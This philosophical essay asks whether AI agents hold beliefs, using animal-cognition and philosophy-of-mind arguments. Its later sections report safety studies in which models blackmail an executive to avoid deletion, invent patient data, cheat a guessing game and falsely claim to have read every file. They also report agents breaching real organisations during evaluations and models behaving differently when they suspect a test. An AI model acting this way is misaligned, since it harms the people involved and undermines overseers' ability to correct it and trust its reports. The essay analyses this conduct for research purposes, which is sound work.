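Poor execution is the most natural explanation for the Llama models in the Trust Game, since reminding them of their expectations improved their play. It may also explain some of the drift in the investment fund. In the runs without the emails, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks, but kept more of the wrong ones as the profit phase got longer. Akke and colleagues explained their models' failure to explore in much the same way.

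### Partial belief

People can sincerely say one thing and act as if they believe another. Someone standing on a glass floor high above a street may say it is safe, mean it, and still cling to the railing. Schwitzgebel describes a professor, Juliet, who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet is more surprised when a Black student makes an insightful comment than when a white student does.

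Schwitzgebel calls cases like this in-between belief. On his account, a belief in equality is made up of dispositions, and Juliet has only some of them. She argues as a believer would, but her expectations don't match what she argues. He thinks it would be misleading to say simply that she believes in equality or that she doesn't, and that no further fact settles the question once we have described what she is disposed to say, do and feel. A representationalist would object that she may have a fully formed belief in equality as well as a biased habit that bypasses it.

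An agent could be in a similar position. It might always say in its summary that it reviewed every file, but always go to the unopened files when it has a bug to find. We could then predict what it would do in either situation without deciding whether it believes that it has read everything. Juliet's reactions are stable over years, though, while most of these experiments follow an agent through one session. Without evidence of a stable pattern, calling a mismatch partial belief tells us no more than calling it inconsistent.

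A mismatch between words and actions doesn't have to mean that the speaker is lying. A person may say that a glass floor is safe and still tremble when she stands on it. We call her sincere partly because she is disposed to act in many other ways that fit the belief, such as letting her children walk on the floor. An observer would need similar evidence from an agent's other actions before attributing a partial belief to it.

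### One source for words and actions

The same model generates an agent's statements and its tool calls. Their agreement can still be evidence of belief, because a person's speech and movements also come from one brain. If a man says the ice is thin and walks around the lake, we think one belief explains both.

An agent's action is hard to interpret because its earlier statement is still in the context window when the model generates the action. In human writing, people who say a file is in the left-hand archive usually then open that archive. A model that has learned this pattern may produce the matching action without any separate information about where the file is.

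Suppose that an agent with a belief about the file's location opens the archive it has just named 90% of the time, and a system that only keeps its text consistent does so 80% of the time. One match then multiplies the odds of belief by 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, and ten independent matches multiply them by about 3.2. The experimenter could instead ask one copy where the file is and watch another copy that hasn't seen the answer. If the agent with a belief still matches 90% of the time, but the other system matches only half the time because it has no earlier answer to follow, ten matches multiply the odds by (0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰, or about 357. These invented numbers show why Yamin and colleagues were right to ask for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. Separate copies still have the same weights, so this removes the influence of the transcript but not that of training.

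Arike and colleagues' agents could see the record of their trades when they stated their goals, so the agreement between their goals and trades is fairly weak evidence of desire. The evidence would be stronger if a goal stated by one copy of an agent predicted what another copy bought next, especially when the available stocks were unlike any in the record.

A mismatch counts against belief mainly when it is haphazard. If an agent's claims and actions both change with irrelevant changes in wording, attributing a belief to it doesn't help to predict either. A mismatch that follows the agent's incentives counts in favour of belief, because the agent must be using the information it denies having. The false claims of completion mostly show that an agent's final report is unreliable evidence of what it has registered. An agent that claims to have read every file may still have an accurate belief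 about which ones it skipped, and the next file it opens is better evidence of that belief than its report.

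## Errors as evidence that an agent misrepresents its environment

Some agents go wrong because they misrepresent their environment. An agent might search for files as if it were in a different folder, for example, or treat a real company's computers as part of an exercise. Like the barking of Malcolm's dog at the wrong tree, such an error can be good evidence of belief, because a false belief would explain it and the facts don't. But an agent can also fail because its connection drops or because the program happens to pick an improbable token, and a false belief isn't needed to explain either failure.

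### What it takes to be wrong

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes Dretske's view that representation in the interesting sense requires "the power to misrepresent, the capacity to get things wrong". Her examples of signs that lack this power are tree rings, which show a tree's age, and smoke, which shows that there is a fire. If a tree grows two rings in one year, the rings don't misrepresent its age, although someone who counts them may get it wrong.

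Dretske's *Experience as Representation* describes a radar screen on which a blip moves just as it would if an aircraft were approaching from the east, although there is no aircraft. The radar is wrong about something specific, namely whether an aircraft is approaching from the east, whereas a radar that has lost power has failed without being wrong about anything.

People give a radar its meaning by how they use it, but an animal's inner states must get their content in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why the simplest theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, can't account for error. Suppose someone sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. On this theory, her state represents cats or crumpled paper, so she hasn't made a mistake. Dretske allows for error by appealing to what a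 state has the function of indicating. A state could have the function of indicating cats and sometimes occur when there is only paper, just as a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it secretes none.

Even when a mechanism has a function, it can be unclear what the mechanism represents. Dretske's marine bacteria use internal magnets to find safe water, and they swim up and die if someone holds a bar magnet above them. They seem to have misrepresented where the safe water was, but the magnets' function may be only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly.

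In 1986, Dretske answered that a creature can misrepresent something only if it can learn any number of new ways of detecting it. If the bacteria could also find safe water by its dimness, a critic could still say that their state merely indicates "magnetic north or dim light". But if they could keep learning new signs, no such list would be complete, and the signs would have only their link to safe water in common. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so every creature's list is complete eventually. The requirement also seems to rule out error in innate perception, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content at all. It is still a useful guide to evidence, because the more ways a creature has of detecting something, the easier it is to say what the creature got wrong. Bennett's rule is useful for much the same reason.

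### Mistakes in animals

Hurley requires that animals be able to make mistakes, so making a mistake in acting for one reason must differ from acting for a different reason. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and it heats the room to 23. We could say that it is aiming at 20 and getting it wrong, or that it is now aiming at 23. On Hurley's view, the thermostat's dispositions don't settle which description is right. She thinks animals can make real mistakes because they control their behaviour in more complex and flexible ways, and because their evolutionary history and surroundings give that behaviour a function. She admits she has no conclusive argument for this.

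A thermostat can't discover an error. If someone bends its metal coil by hand, it responds as if the temperature had changed. Allen suggests looking for creatures that can distinguish how things seem from how they are, as people do when they touch something to check what they see.

His example is an experiment in which a low-ranking male vervet monkey was alone with an infant while the infant's mother sat behind a partition. The male was less aggressive towards the infant when he could see the mother through clear glass than when she was behind sheet metal or a one-way mirror. But she could see through the mirror, and the females' later aggression towards the males depended on what they had seen. After a few such experiences, males spent more time inspecting a one-way mirror in their cage than interacting with the infant.

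These males seem to have believed falsely that nobody was watching and then to have started to doubt it. Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, and he heard about the inspections only in conversation. A one-way mirror also shows a monkey its own reflection, which might interest it for other reasons. But we would then expect the monkey to inspect the mirror from the start.

In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), Allen goes further and proposes looking for animals that monitor their own errors in telling things apart. He argues that only an internal representation could explain this ability. But a creature may not need the ability to have false beliefs. Hurley points out that an animal could learn that an action is a bad way to get what it wants without understanding that its perceptions had misled it. The male vervet has to change what he does around mirrors, but he doesn't have to recognize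 that he was wrong.

### Four marks of a false belief

Together, these arguments suggest four marks that distinguish a false belief from a malfunction.

- The error has a definite content. We can say what the creature takes to be true, as we can say what the radar got wrong.
- It guides several different actions. Hurley describes a devaluation test in which rats immediately become less willing to approach the place where sugar arrives, but go on pressing the lever for it until they have encountered the sugar again. If they falsely believed that they still liked the sugar, they should also keep approaching it. A failure to connect what they have learned with the lever explains the pressing better.
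- Those actions would make sense if the content were true. A male vervet that wants to avoid the mother's anger has less to fear if she can't see him.
- The creature gives it up on contrary evidence. People sometimes cling to false beliefs, so failing to show this mark counts less against belief than showing it counts in favour.

A malfunction may show one of these marks by chance. A speedometer stuck at 100 miles per hour has a definite content, but it still reads 100 when the car is parked.

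### Wrong folders and invented results

Song and colleagues' classification of agent failures includes cases where the agent has the wrong idea of its current position in the environment. Suppose an agent has moved into a folder called "archive" but carries on as if it were still in "reports". It tries to open one file, copy another and enter a subfolder, all of which are only in "reports". All three commands fail, though they would have worked in "reports".

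Suppose an agent that believes it is in "reports" gives a command like this 90% of the time, and an agent producing faulty commands at random does so 20% of the time. If the commands are independent, the first agent is (0.9 / 0.2)³ ≈ 91 times as likely as the second to give three of them. The real figure would be lower, because an agent can copy part of one command into the next. If the agent then checks its location, changes folder and repeats all three commands correctly, it also shows the fourth mark.

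Song and colleagues wouldn't count that as a failure. They leave out errors that agents correct without any effect on the outcome, such as a syntax error in a command. That is reasonable in a study of why agents fail, but some of the best evidence of false belief comes from errors that agents correct. A collection of failures will therefore tend to understate how much agents resemble believers.

The study separates errors of judgment from errors of execution. An agent asked to change a flight booking, for example, has to judge whether the airline's rules allow the change and, if they do, make it. An agent that wrongly refuses may believe that the rules forbid the change. If so, we would expect it also to tell the customer that the ticket can't be changed, and perhaps to suggest buying a new one. An agent that judges correctly but enters the wrong booking number may have no false belief about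 the rules.

Invented observations are harder to classify. Suppose a search for a contract returns nothing, but the agent writes that the contract is worth $40,000 and uses this figure in a budget and an email. The error has definite content and guides two sensible actions, but the agent may just be copying the figure from its context window. To test this, an experimenter could put the real contract, for $65,000, in the folder. If the agent corrects both the budget and the email, it was treating $40,000 as information about the contract. That is much less likely if it reads the contract and leaves both unchanged.

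She could also run 20 copies of the agent from the point just before it wrote the figure. If 18 write $40,000, something in the model or the earlier text makes that value likely. If they write 20 different values, the agent probably had no belief about the contract's value until it wrote one down. It could still have acquired a belief by writing the figure, much as a man who writes a guessed date in his diary may later rely on it.

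Making something up doesn't always involve a false belief about it. A forger who fills in a missing date knows he doesn't know the real one. An agent may also knowingly make up a date if it thinks nothing real depends on it.

### A test, a trap, a puzzle or a game

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers studied what Gemini, the company's language model, took its situation to be when it behaved unethically. They used three artificial environments:

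- A set of 40 workplace tasks, each with two versions that the model attempted five times, for 400 runs. In one task, a clinic must have complete patient records to pass an audit, but some data is missing. The agent can make up the missing data or let the clinic fail.
- A guessing game with 60 runs, in which the agent has 15 attempts to find a number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess it learns whether the number is higher or lower, but 30% of these answers are false. With reliable answers, ten guesses would be enough. With these, even an excellent player will often fail, but the agent can cheat by opening the file that contains the number.
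- A story with 100 runs, in which the model plays Alex, an AI system that an executive is about to delete. Alex has read emails that reveal the executive's affair and can blackmail him.

Another language model read Gemini's reasoning and scored it from 0 to 5 for signs that Gemini thought the situation was not what it seemed. The researchers counted scores of 2 or more as clear signs. In those runs, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. Its behaviour depended on what it thought the situation really was:

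| What Gemini took the situation to be | Unethical actions, compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap meant to provoke a violation | It avoided them |
| A test of its ethics or safety | Fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of ability | More |
| A simulation or role-play | More |

Gemini was right that the environments were artificial, but usually wrong when it took them for puzzles. The error was specific, since Gemini's reasoning often named a type of hacking contest in which players win by unconventional means. In the guessing game, Gemini was partly right, because the prompt said that the problem measured reasoning ability. But it wrongly thought that any way of getting the number would count, although the prompt also prohibited cheating.

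Gemini's actions also fit with its having mistaken the environments for puzzles or invitations to role-play. Google DeepMind's researchers point out that its conduct would have been easier to justify if the environments had been either of these. People may bluff in a card game or play a blackmailer on stage without doing anything wrong.

The evidence for the other two marks is weaker. Gemini took the situation for a puzzle while doing things as different as blackmail and adding invented experience to a job application, but it did these in separate runs. They show a tendency of the model, not that one instance used one false belief for several purposes. The study also didn't test whether Gemini would give up the idea. An experimenter could wait until Gemini had called the audit a puzzle, then let it find a note describing the exercise as a test of honesty. If Gemini then stopped inventing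 patient data, but didn't stop when the note was about the clinic's opening hours, it would have shown the fourth mark.

In some runs, Gemini's reasoning described its task in conflicting ways. In one, it identified the task as a classic test of AI ethics and wondered whether it was a trap, but then manipulated the data and called the task "an incredibly clever puzzle". Manipulating the data made no sense if Gemini believed throughout that someone was testing its ethics and wanted to pass. It may have changed its mind or lost track of its first conclusion, or that conclusion may never have guided its actions.

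### When the model says the scenario is real

The deletion story comes from Anthropic experiments that Lynch and colleagues reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In one version, the prompt told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it said the situation was a test.

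The situation was always a test, so the model was wrong whenever it said the situation was real. Its actions fit this error, at least if it wanted to avoid deletion, because blackmail could save Alex only if the executive was real. A model that expects researchers to grade its conduct instead has a reason to behave well.

Claude behaved worse when it said the scenario was real, while Gemini often behaved worse when it thought the scenario was fake. These results are compatible, because someone who thinks a situation is artificial will act differently if she expects to be judged morally than if she expects a prize for ingenuity. An observer can't tell what an agent wants from an act of blackmail without knowing whether the agent thought anyone would be hurt. A test can therefore overestimate or underestimate how badly a model will behave in real use. Google DeepMind's researchers add that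 a model that easily slips into puzzle-solving might also do so in a real situation that resembles a puzzle.

That danger is relevant to a disclosure Anthropic made in July 2026. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A breach in such an evaluation is consistent with the model mistaking a real organisation for part of the exercise, recognising that it is real and carrying on, or never registering the difference.

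The four marks would help distinguish them. If a model believes that a target is part of the exercise, it should also act in other ways as if the people and data it finds there are invented, for example when it writes its notes and final report. If it finds clear evidence that the customers are real and wants to avoid harming them, it should stop. If it notes that the customers are real but continues, a false belief no longer explains its actions.

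### Explanation or excuse

Much of the evidence about what these models took to be real comes from their written reasoning, which may only rationalise what they do, as when a man who wants to keep a wallet he has found persuades himself that its owner is rich. Millière and Buckner's warning that a model's written reasoning can have little to do with its answer also applies here.

Google DeepMind's researchers think Gemini had little motive to make excuses. Evaluations usually judge a model by its actions, so a model that commits blackmail fails even if it calls the situation a puzzle. To gain anything from a false excuse, the model would have to foresee that researchers might read its reasoning and forgive it, and current models show little sign of planning that far ahead.

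This is a good reply to the suspicion that Gemini was trying to fool its judges. It is a weaker reply to the suspicion that Gemini was rationalising in the ordinary way, which takes no planning. The man with the wallet doesn't expect anyone to read his thoughts. A model could also produce excuses without any motive, because dubious acts in human writing often come with a justification.

The order of the reasoning sometimes helps show whether a thought led to an action. In one run of the deletion story, Gemini drafted the blackmail email first. It then described the prompt in its reasoning as a safety exercise in which the AI has material for blackmail, and concluded that the email fitted perfectly. Unless Gemini had already had this thought without writing it down, the thought can't have led to the draft, though it may have affected the decision to send the email. In other runs, Gemini first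 listed details that made the story look like a puzzle, such as the strict deadline and a chief executive who couldn't be reached on a ten-hour flight. We would expect a conclusion drawn from evidence to form this way, but a person looking for an excuse would point to the same details.

The researchers accept that their results don't show that Gemini's view of its situation caused its actions. They mention evidence from Anthropic that comes closer to showing this for Claude. When Anthropic's researchers altered Claude's internal activity so that Claude mentioned being in a test less often, Claude misbehaved more. But a side effect of the alteration could have caused the increase.

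Changing the evidence in the environment would avoid that problem. Suppose an experimenter runs the clinic task 100 times with the records in a folder called "patients" and 100 times with the same records in a folder called "level 3". Everything else stays the same, including what the agent stands to gain. With the second name, Gemini calls the task a puzzle in 60% of runs instead of 20%, and invents data in 50% instead of 30%. Let *p* be the rate of invention when Gemini takes the task for a puzzle, and *q* the rate when it doesn't. If the folder's name matters only because it affects what Gemini takes the task to be, then

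0.2*p* + 0.8*q* = 0.3
0.6*p* + 0.4*q* = 0.5

so *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.2. Taking the task for a puzzle would raise the rate of invention from 20% to 70%. If the puzzle were only an excuse, the new name should make Gemini mention puzzles more often but leave the rate of invention at about 30%.

An experiment like this would also help when a model's reasoning doesn't mention whether the clinic is fictional, because the model may still be treating it as fictional. The researchers found many runs with only faint signs that Gemini doubted the story, and they set these aside to keep only the clear cases. If the folder's name changed how often a model invented data, that would be evidence that the model was taking into account whether the clinic was real, even if its reasoning never mentioned it.

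## Imitation of human action as a rival explanation

If a folder's name changes how often Gemini invents patient data, a sceptic can explain this as imitation. People also make things up more freely in a game than in a clinic, and plenty of text describes them doing so. Gemini may have learned to produce what people produce in each setting without believing it is in either. The same explanation fits most of the experiments on agents. People check a timetable when they are unsure of a train's time and stop fetching reports that nobody reads, and language models have learned from accounts of both.

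### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described a similar problem for sentience, the capacity to feel, in an *Aeon* essay that YFile (2023) also carried. They begin with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to think that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. LaMDA had written to him that being turned off "would be exactly like death for me". Those words would be evidence of fear if a person had written them. But LaMDA's training data contained many human descriptions of fear, along with signs of which ones people found believable, so it could produce a convincing description whether or not it felt anything.

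Andrews and Birch use the term "gaming" for when a system that isn't sentient uses human data to mimic behaviour that tends to persuade people that it is. The system needn't intend to deceive anyone. Even if a model kept bringing up its feelings when a user only wanted an advertisement for a soldering iron, that wouldn't rule out gaming, because people have written about such behaviour, including Andrews and Birch, and their example will become training data.

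The problem also affects evidence from action. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes a pained face when pressed, to help doctors learn how hard to press during an examination. Its designers modelled this response on people, so the face is no evidence that the robot is in pain, although it would be good evidence in a person. Scientists also rely on behaviour when they attribute pain to octopuses and crabs, which may nurse a wound or give up something valuable to avoid a severe stimulus. But these animals haven't learned from human data, so when one of them shows many such signs, sentience is the best explanation. Birch says much the same in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI* of mice, which don't know what people find persuasive.

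People usually act on beliefs, so an agent whose training favoured doing what people did might show the features that make an animal's actions evidence of belief, whether or not the agent has any beliefs. This could happen even though the agent gains nothing by persuading anyone that it believes, for example, that a file is in the archive.

### What agents learn from

Much of the text in pretraining describes people's actions. A post on a programming forum may list the commands someone tried, the error that followed each one and the change that worked. A detective story may explain why the inspector searched the boathouse first. A model that learns to continue such texts learns which action usually follows which discovery.

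Developers also train agents on recordings of people using computers. *OpenCUA* (2025) presents a tool that records someone's work as an instruction *I* followed by pairs of screen states *s* and actions *a*:

(I, ⟨s₀, a₀⟩, ⟨s₁, a₁⟩, …, ⟨s_T, a_T⟩)

For each human action, such as pressing a key or dragging the mouse, an agent can output a matching command. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) draws on 22,625 tasks that people carried out on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. *CUA-Suite* (2026) provides about 55 hours of video of experts doing 10,000 tasks in 87 applications, and records every cursor movement.

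Other recordings come from the internet. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) describes how to turn screen-recorded tutorials into training data, and *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) extracted over 53,000 sequences of actions from videos of people using computers. A video shows the screen but not the mouse button, so the system in *Watch and Learn* infers each action from two successive screens. If a menu is closed in one and open in the next, the person probably clicked on it.

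In April 2026, Meta was installing software to record its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training* quotes a spokesman's explanation that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* that by June Meta planned to pause the programme while it looked into security concerns.

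Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever actions earned a reward, whether or not a person would have taken them. For actions learned this way, habit is a more serious rival explanation to belief than imitation is. But human influence remains, because reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already learned from human text. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) points out that what an agent can discover by exploring depends on what it can already do. Human recordings can also affect the reward. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* trains a model to judge from video whether an agent has succeeded, and people produced more than two-fifths of the recordings it uses.

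### How much imitation weakens the evidence

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that an agent has beliefs about the files it works with. She then watches it find a renamed file and correct every script that used the old name. She thinks an agent with beliefs would act this flexibly with probability 0.8, and an agent without them with probability 0.1. With even odds at the start, the probability of belief becomes

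0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89

Then she learns that the agent trained on thousands of records of people doing exactly this. She decides that even without beliefs, it would have done the same with probability 0.7. The result is now

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.53

Imitation has removed most of the evidence for belief, but it isn't evidence against belief. Andrews and Birch say that a marker loses its evidential value when a system can game it. Strictly, a marker loses all of its value only if it is equally probable whether or not the system has the trait it is meant to indicate.

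Watching the agent correct nine more sets of scripts wouldn't help much. The training that explains the first repair probably explains the others, so they aren't independent evidence. An observer would learn more from an action that human data makes unlikely, because the figure of 0.7 applies only to a common kind of repair.

### Whether imitating belief is having it

The calculation assumes that an agent could do all this without having beliefs. The corresponding assumption about sentience is easy to accept, since a man who pretends to be in pain isn't in pain, however convincing he is. But suppose a man pretends to know a city. He leads his visitors to the station from wherever they are, gets around closed roads and allows more time when one of them is on crutches. He knows the way to the station, even if he started out pretending. Belief seems more like knowing the way than like pain,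 because much of what makes something a belief is what it does.

For an interpretationist, predictable behaviour is enough for belief, however the system came to behave that way. A representationalist can also accept that an agent got its beliefs by learning to imitate people, as long as the learning produced the right inner states. Children, for example, learn to look both ways by copying their parents, and they still have beliefs about traffic.

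Shanahan, in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, asks whether it could make sense to call agents conscious if they are "mere" simulations of human behaviour. It is harder to call an imitation of belief "mere" if it does everything belief does, but it may do so only in familiar situations. The man in the city might have memorised the walk to the station from three popular hotels, and nobody would notice until a visitor was staying at a fourth. Human records contain many examples of people who find one folder empty and look in the next, but much less about what to do in situations nobody has faced. In those situations, a belief would still be useful but a memorised response wouldn't.

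*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a related criticism of research on AI scheming. It accepts that researchers may reasonably infer beliefs and goals from the right behaviour, but argues that the behaviour they report often isn't enough. In one study, models did better than chance at identifying which transcripts came from evaluations, and the researchers called this "evaluation awareness". But a person who believes she is being tested may prepare differently, take fewer risks and wonder who will see the results. A model's success at sorting transcripts is poor evidence that it would do any of these things.

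### Methods from animal psychology

Animal psychologists have long had to deal with behaviour that looked more intelligent than it was. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz recommend that AI researchers use animal psychologists' methods. One of their examples is Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s that seemed to answer sums by tapping a hoof but was responding to cues his owner gave unconsciously. A modern example is a neural network that identifies objects in photographs as well as people do, but fails when the images are altered in ways people can't see, because it relies mostly on textures and other superficial features.

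An animal or a model can also fail a test of an ability it has. In one experiment, a person puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind something, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs do badly at finding the treat, and researchers once concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the dogs were following the container, and other tests suggest that they can keep track of hidden objects. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to language models that fail at sums such as 100,100,100 + 999,999. A program splits numbers into chunks of several digits before the model receives them, and the model does much better if the program splits them from right to left.

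They conclude that researchers should list the possible explanations of a success or failure, including ones that would be strange for a human, and design tests that separate them. Imitation is harder to test for than the cues Hans followed. An experimenter can move the owner out of the horse's sight and ask another sum, but she can't remove the human text from a model already trained on it. She can only change the task so that the text helps less, or train a different model.

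### Unfamiliar environments

Suppose an experimenter builds a text editor in which the button marked "save" throws away the latest changes and the button marked "discard" keeps them. An agent tries both buttons and sees the results. The experimenter then gives it a document whose changes it has to keep. In nearly all human records, people in this position press "save". An agent that has formed a belief about the buttons should press "discard", and it should press "save" when it wants to get rid of its changes. If it does both, copying the usual human action doesn't explain its behavior.

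A sceptic could answer that people who discover a mislabelled button also switch to the other one, and that the agent has learned this more general pattern. But the pattern would have to be something like "find out what each button does, then press the one that gets you what you want". A system that reliably does this with new buttons and new goals is behaving in the way we use belief and desire to explain. So the imitation explanation becomes less of a rival to belief as it covers more new cases. A representationalist would still want to know whether the agent has a state that represents what the buttons do.

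New names alone don't make an environment unfamiliar. Bugaud's text mazes are based on well-known rodent experiments, and a model may have learned how such experiments work from published descriptions. It is safer to generate the rules at random after training has ended. The experimenter should also include rules that make the usual human action fail, as the editor does. Otherwise, an agent can succeed by taking that action.

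### Agents without human data

An agent that has never learned from people can't be imitating them. The small reinforcement-learning program in Bugaud's study is such an agent, but it failed every spatial maze. A more capable program might do better, but we would learn little from its success about language-model agents, because they get most of their abilities from human text.

A partial version of this remedy is more useful. Developers could remove every account of one sort of activity from the training data, then see whether the agent learns it from its own results. The researchers who trained Othello-GPT did something similar when they withheld all games with a certain opening. Removing an activity from trillions of words is much harder, because people describe the same activity in so many ways. Accounts of searching for a lost key, for example, have a lot in common with accounts of searching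 for an escaped dog or a missing invoice. If some of these accounts remained, an agent that searched well might still be imitating them.

### Choices unlike human ones

If agents are imitating people, their choices should resemble people's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares 175 people with five language models in a game that lets players set their own goals. On each turn, a player chooses one of six potions and tries to make it by picking two or four ingredients in the right order. The game shows whether the recipe was correct. After a short practice, players have 144 turns to do as they like. They are then tested on all six potions, which nobody told them to expect. The people earned nothing extra for learning the recipes.

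Each model played 50 times. The last of them, Centaur, is a model that other researchers trained on psychology experiments to predict what people do. These are the average results:

| Player | Correct recipes in free play | Correct recipes in the surprise test | Chose the same potion as on the previous turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
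| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

People tended to learn one recipe after another and then practise them, whereas GPT-5 usually found one that worked and kept making the same potion. Its median test score was 17%, about what a player who knew one of the six recipes would get. When the researchers had it reason step by step, it repeated its choice even more often, 98% of the time.

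Telling the models to behave like the human participants hardly made their behavior more like people's. GPT-5 then repeated its previous choice 95% of the time, while Gemini's rate fell from 53% to 33%, further from that of people. The differences between models and people also remained when Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions and ingredients with invented words, and when the newer GPT-5.4 played the same on-screen version of the game as people.

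This is evidence that these models don't simply do what a typical person would do. Even Centaur, which researchers had trained to behave like people in experiments, differed from people in most respects. But a model can fail to behave like a person without acting on a belief. In all 50 games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first potion on the list most often, and it kept choosing that potion although it rarely got the recipe right. A tendency to pick the first option, or to continue what is already in the context window, explains this better than imitation or a sensible belief about recipes.

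GPT-5 may have repeated its choice because it believed that one recipe worked and wanted as many successes as possible, or out of habit, since it had a long record of choosing that potion and succeeding. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations with a devaluation test, announcing halfway through that the potion is now worthless. If GPT-5 immediately switched to another potion, habit would be a much weaker explanation.

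On several measures Gemini chose potions much as people did, and imitation might explain why it tried many of them. But imitation doesn't explain how Gemini knew the recipes. These differed between versions of the game, so it could hardly have got them from its training text. It learned nearly all of them by playing, and still scored 98% in the test when the names were invented words.

Gemini could use this information when someone else chose the potion, which is some evidence that the information was decoupled. The evidence that it combined what it had learned is weaker. The test included two new potions whose recipes a player could work out from the others, and Gemini got these right only 9% of the time, compared with 15% for people.

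An agent's errors, like its choices, can help distinguish belief from imitation. An error that people often make could be copied from them, and one that nobody makes could be a malfunction. The best evidence of belief would be an error that people wouldn't make but that fits what the agent has seen. Suppose someone repairs the editor overnight without telling the agent, so that "save" saves again. If the agent presses "discard" the next morning and loses its work, it has made a mistake that hardly any person has made, and a false belief about the buttons explains it.

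### Joining internal evidence with behaviour

Andrews and Birch think we can solve the gaming problem for sentience only by looking at deep features of a system's architecture, such as the types of computation it performs. They also think current theories of consciousness aren't ready to identify those features, because those theories rest on evidence from humans. For belief, representationalists have clearer proposals about what to look for.

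Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that looking inside a model isn't enough to identify belief either. They say probes can't easily distinguish belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which is treating something as true when deciding how to act. A lawyer may treat her client's innocence as settled throughout a trial while privately thinking he is guilty. A probe that detected "my client is innocent" in court might give the same reading for her as for a lawyer who believed it.

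A belief should stay much the same from one setting to another and respond to evidence, while acceptance depends on what is practical. Friedman and Duede therefore recommend observing models under many conditions, with different prompts, available tools and text in the context window. They compare studying isolated mechanisms to studying a single feather, from which nobody would guess that birds fly.

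Raising the stakes won't always distinguish acceptance from belief. Suppose an agent relies on a sales figure in a draft budget but checks it before making a payment. It may only have accepted the figure, or it may have been 90% confident in it and checked because an error would now cost more. Contrary evidence is a better test. If the agent finds that the figure is wrong, it should stop believing it in every task, but it could still accept it in the draft, for example because the user asked it to assume the figure, while using the correct one for the payment.

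Friedman and Duede also suggest that researchers can answer many practical questions about language models without deciding whether the models have mental states. That may be true of questions such as when to trust a model, but it doesn't solve the gaming problem for belief. Observing more behaviour doesn't help unless the conditions are unfamiliar, because imitation could produce that behaviour too. Internal evidence helps because an experimenter can directly change a state inside the model and see what depends on it.

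With the mislabelled editor, she could alter an internal signal that differs between agents that have found the buttons swapped and agents that have found them normal. If the signal carries a belief, altering it in an agent that found them swapped should make the agent go back to pressing "save" to keep its changes and "discard" to get rid of them, and stop warning others about the labels.

A model that imitates people may still be representing what the person it is imitating believes, as a novelist keeps track of what her characters know. To check, the experimenter could add a colleague who has never used the editor. A model that follows the situation should represent both that the colleague expects "save" to save and that it doesn't, and act on the second. The experimenter could then alter each representation separately. If changing the first affects only the agent's predictions about the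 colleague, and changing the second affects which button the agent presses, the second guides the agent's actions as a belief would.
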